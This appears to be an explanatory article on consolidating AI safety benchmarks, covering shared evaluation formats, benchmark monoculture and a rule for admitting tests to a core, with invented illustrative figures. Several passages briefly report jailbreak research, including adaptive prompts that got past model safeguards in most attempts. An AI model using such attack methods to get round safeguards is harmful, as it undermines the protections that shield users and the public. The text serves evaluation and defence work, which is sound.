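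AILuminate also has rivals. On 1 December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with a new one of its own. Artificial Analysis developed the accompanying list of risks with Nvidia and Microsoft, and Microsoft also backs the AILuminate assurance programme. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had also started building a benchmark. If all three continue, the industry will have several common tests rather than one.

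### Sharing results in one format

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of evaluation researchers, has taken a less ambitious approach with Every Eval Ever. Its members collect scores from papers, public rankings and test programs, and store them in a standard format. A record can include who ran the test, how they accessed the model, which settings they used, whether a high score is good or bad, and the model's responses to individual items.

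About 40 researchers gave detailed feedback on the format, and about 110 more commented informally. The project's core maintainers have the final say in disputes. Contributors can correct or retract a record but can't quietly change it. If two people report different scores for one model, both scores stay in the database.

By May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results on 2,273 benchmarks. The team conservatively estimates that repeating the tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so sharing results could prevent a lot of duplicated work. But none of the 25 benchmarks with the most results is mainly about safety.

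The records are also incomplete. About 98% don't identify the platform that ran the model, although the same model can behave differently on different platforms. The standard format makes these gaps visible, but it can't recover information the original researchers never recorded.

Stanford AIMS's *AdvPrompter* page is an example of a more detailed record. It covers 50 prompts that researchers sent to one model, with and without a defence against jailbreaks, and gives the judge's label for each response. Other researchers could use these data to see which prompts got past the defence, without running the test again, but not to compare models, because only one was tested.

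In September 2026 the coalition extended this work to reproducibility in a joint effort with the UK AI Security Institute, described in Avijit Ghosh's *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (2026).

### Does consolidation reduce the number of benchmarks?

None of these projects has clearly reduced the total number of benchmarks. RedBench pooled 37 datasets, but they still exist separately, so it added a 38th. Artificial Analysis combined four evaluations and added a fifth. A shared format makes old results easier to find and reuse, but it also makes new benchmarks easier to publish.

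The total number of benchmarks may be the wrong thing to measure, though. A buyer can compare two models if both have been tested on a few of the same good benchmarks, however many others exist. In 2024, the release documents for most pairs of leading models had no public safety dataset in common. Developers could have fixed this by agreeing to report results on one dataset, without dropping any of the other 143 in the catalogue.

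Buyers could also get comparable scores from a single evaluator that runs many tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports results from the company's own 17 benchmarks. The company has run one of them, a test of safeguards against chemical weapons misuse, on 54 models. Gray Swan runs its benchmarks on each new model, so nobody has to persuade developers to use them. But it keeps the test items private to prevent contamination, so outsiders have to trust its choice of items and its scoring.

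### What a shared test can do better

Besides producing comparable scores, a large shared project can afford expertise that a three-person team, like the one behind Refuse-200, can't. For example, MLCommons commissioned a Stanford psychiatry group to study responses about suicide, because ordinary annotators may miss dangerous ones. It also commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on each of two hazards, with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists.

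Researchers can also check one important benchmark much more thoroughly than 200 minor ones. Ghosh and colleagues published a long list of ways AILuminate could mislead people, along with the precautions they had and hadn't taken. They had avoided taking prompts from public sources but hadn't searched the web for copies. They also admit that the uncertainty in a result can span more than one grade, which tells buyers that a difference between grades may not be real.

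MLCommons compares standard AI tests to the New Car Assessment Program, which gives cars star ratings for safety. It says the market share of five-star vehicles rose from almost nothing to over 86% in one large market. The precedent is encouraging, but regulation and better technology probably contributed to the rise. Crash tests also resemble real crashes much more closely than a set of blunt requests resembles the ways people misuse chatbots. A shared test with poorly chosen items would give every developer a reason to improve the wrong thing.

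### What a shared test would miss

Organisations that want broad agreement tend to choose harms that most people already agree about. Artificial Analysis left bias, manipulation and ideological preference out of its index because the right response is a matter of judgment. It also left out data privacy, where context matters a great deal, and plans to cover all these areas later. This is a sensible way to start, but if developers used only this index, they would have no public measure of some of the hardest problems.

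Specialists also need tests that would not suit everyone. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark that Scale AI built with help from US government experts. It tests whether models recognise chemistry questions whose answers could support either legitimate research or an attack. A general refusal test can't determine which of these questions models should refuse, because refusing every difficult chemistry question would also block useful research.

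Languages pose a similar problem, because a translated test can have perfect grammar and still miss the insults, scams and threats that people actually use. The AI Index lists dozens of new benchmarks for African, Asian and European languages. Most test knowledge or language skills, so they don't fill the gap in safety testing, but they show that local teams can build tests that a central organisation might never create.

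Attacks may also need to differ from model to model. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used a program that kept adjusting its prompts to get past a model's safeguards. Its success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that worked on one model were often less effective on another. A fixed set of prompts gives every model the same test, but it may miss the attacks that work best on each model.

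A single test also gives developers a clear target for training. With several varied tests, a model tuned to one would be more likely to do badly on another. Using several tests helps only if they differ, and many safety benchmarks share items and formats.

### The risk of a monoculture

According to *Position* (2026), the sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson describe benchmarking as an "epistemic monoculture", meaning that a field relies so heavily on one way of judging work that it neglects other goals.

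Eriksson and colleagues summarise the argument that benchmarks favour progress that researchers can measure quickly and express as a number. Deep learning, the approach behind today's language models, suits benchmarks well because larger models and more data reliably raise scores. After deep learning took off around 2014, several other approaches to AI rapidly faded, and Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to the narrowness of benchmarks. They argue that if scientists need record scores to publish in top venues, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods".

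Funders can strongly influence whether a field shares benchmarks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA, the US military research agency, with making shared tests the norm in AI research. Those tests also encouraged the shift from hand-written rules to machine learning. A government that paid for one official safety benchmark could steer safety research in a similar way. If the benchmark measured refusals, researchers could raise scores by making models refuse more reliably, but better ways to monitor a model after release might not improve its score, even if they prevented more harm.

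It is hard to tell how much benchmarks contributed to the decline of the older approaches, since deep learning also worked better on many practical tasks. But the argument doesn't depend entirely on that history, because *Position* also cites evidence that which model looks best often depends more on the test set than on the method. If everyone used a single test, an arbitrary choice of items could influence the whole field.

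However, having many benchmarks doesn't prevent a monoculture. Yu and colleagues found that most safety benchmarks rely mainly on pass or fail rates. A field with 200 similar refusal tests could be less diverse than one with a refusal test, a long-conversation study, an agent test and a survey of real incidents.

### A small core and temporary specialist tests

A middle position would be to maintain a shared core of perhaps ten benchmarks while researchers remain free to build any others they need. Independent evaluators would run the core tests on every major model and publish the results. Paid staff would maintain the code, replace leaked items and retire tests that are no longer useful. Upkeep would come to about £40,000 a year, based on the earlier estimate of about £4,000 per benchmark for Inspect Evals. Running the tests and keeping items private would add to that cost.

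Teams that build specialist tests would have fewer obligations. A team could build one to investigate a new jailbreak, publish the result and give the test an expiry date, without having to maintain it long term. If the problem proved lasting and widespread, the core's maintainers could adopt the test or write a better version.

The difficult part is deciding who chooses the core. Companies might prefer tests their models pass, and governments might prefer tests that reflect their politics. The United States and China are unlikely to agree on which political statements are harmful, but they might agree on a test of whether models help with biological weapons. Several regional cores that share a few tests would be more realistic than a single global one.

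### When should a new benchmark join the core?

As a starting rule, a new benchmark should rank models differently from existing ones, for a reason that matters. Maintainers can use statistics to check whether the rankings differ, but they will need people to judge whether the reason matters.

Random error complicates the first check. Two benchmarks can disagree just because each has too few items to rank models precisely. Statisticians allow for this using each test's reliability, which is how closely another set of similar items would be expected to reproduce its results:

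Corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose the Refuse-200 team applies to join a core that already has a refusal test in English. The team submits two versions, the original and one that Hausa speakers in Nigeria have written from scratch. The maintainers run both on 30 models and get these invented results:

| | English version | Hausa version |
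|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the new test | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Reliability of the core refusal test | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Observed correlation with the core test | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Corrected correlation | 0.93 | 0.49 |

The English version ranks the models almost exactly as the core test does, so the maintainers reject it. The Hausa version ranks them very differently. With 30 models, the 95% interval for its observed correlation with the core test is 0.11 to 0.70, compared with 0.76 to 0.94 for the English version, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

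But the Hausa version might rank models differently only because the judge model or some of the tested models don't understand Hausa. In a trial with images, MLCommons found that some models looked "safe by accident" because they had misunderstood the request. The maintainers should therefore ask Hausa speakers to read responses from the models whose ranks changed most.

If one model ranks 4th in English and 25th in Hausa, and the readers find that it gives usable instructions for fraud in Hausa, that is a good reason to admit the test. If another model rises from 20th in English to 3rd in Hausa because it replies with nonsense, the team should first change the scoring so that nonsense doesn't count as a refusal.

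The rule would still reject some useful tests. If every model's refusal rate fell by 30 percentage points in Hausa, the ranking might not change, but a Nigerian company would want to know. Similarly, a test of a dangerous ability that no current model has can't rank those models, but it could give an early warning when a new model succeeds. The rule should therefore also admit a benchmark if its scores could change a decision about whether or where to release a model.

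The maintainers could apply the same rule to benchmarks already in the core and drop any that no longer add information. Otherwise a benchmark could stay in the core just because it was added first.

If the English version of Refuse-200 were rejected, the team could still publish it. The maintainers could also use its 20 most informative requests to replace leaked items in the core test.
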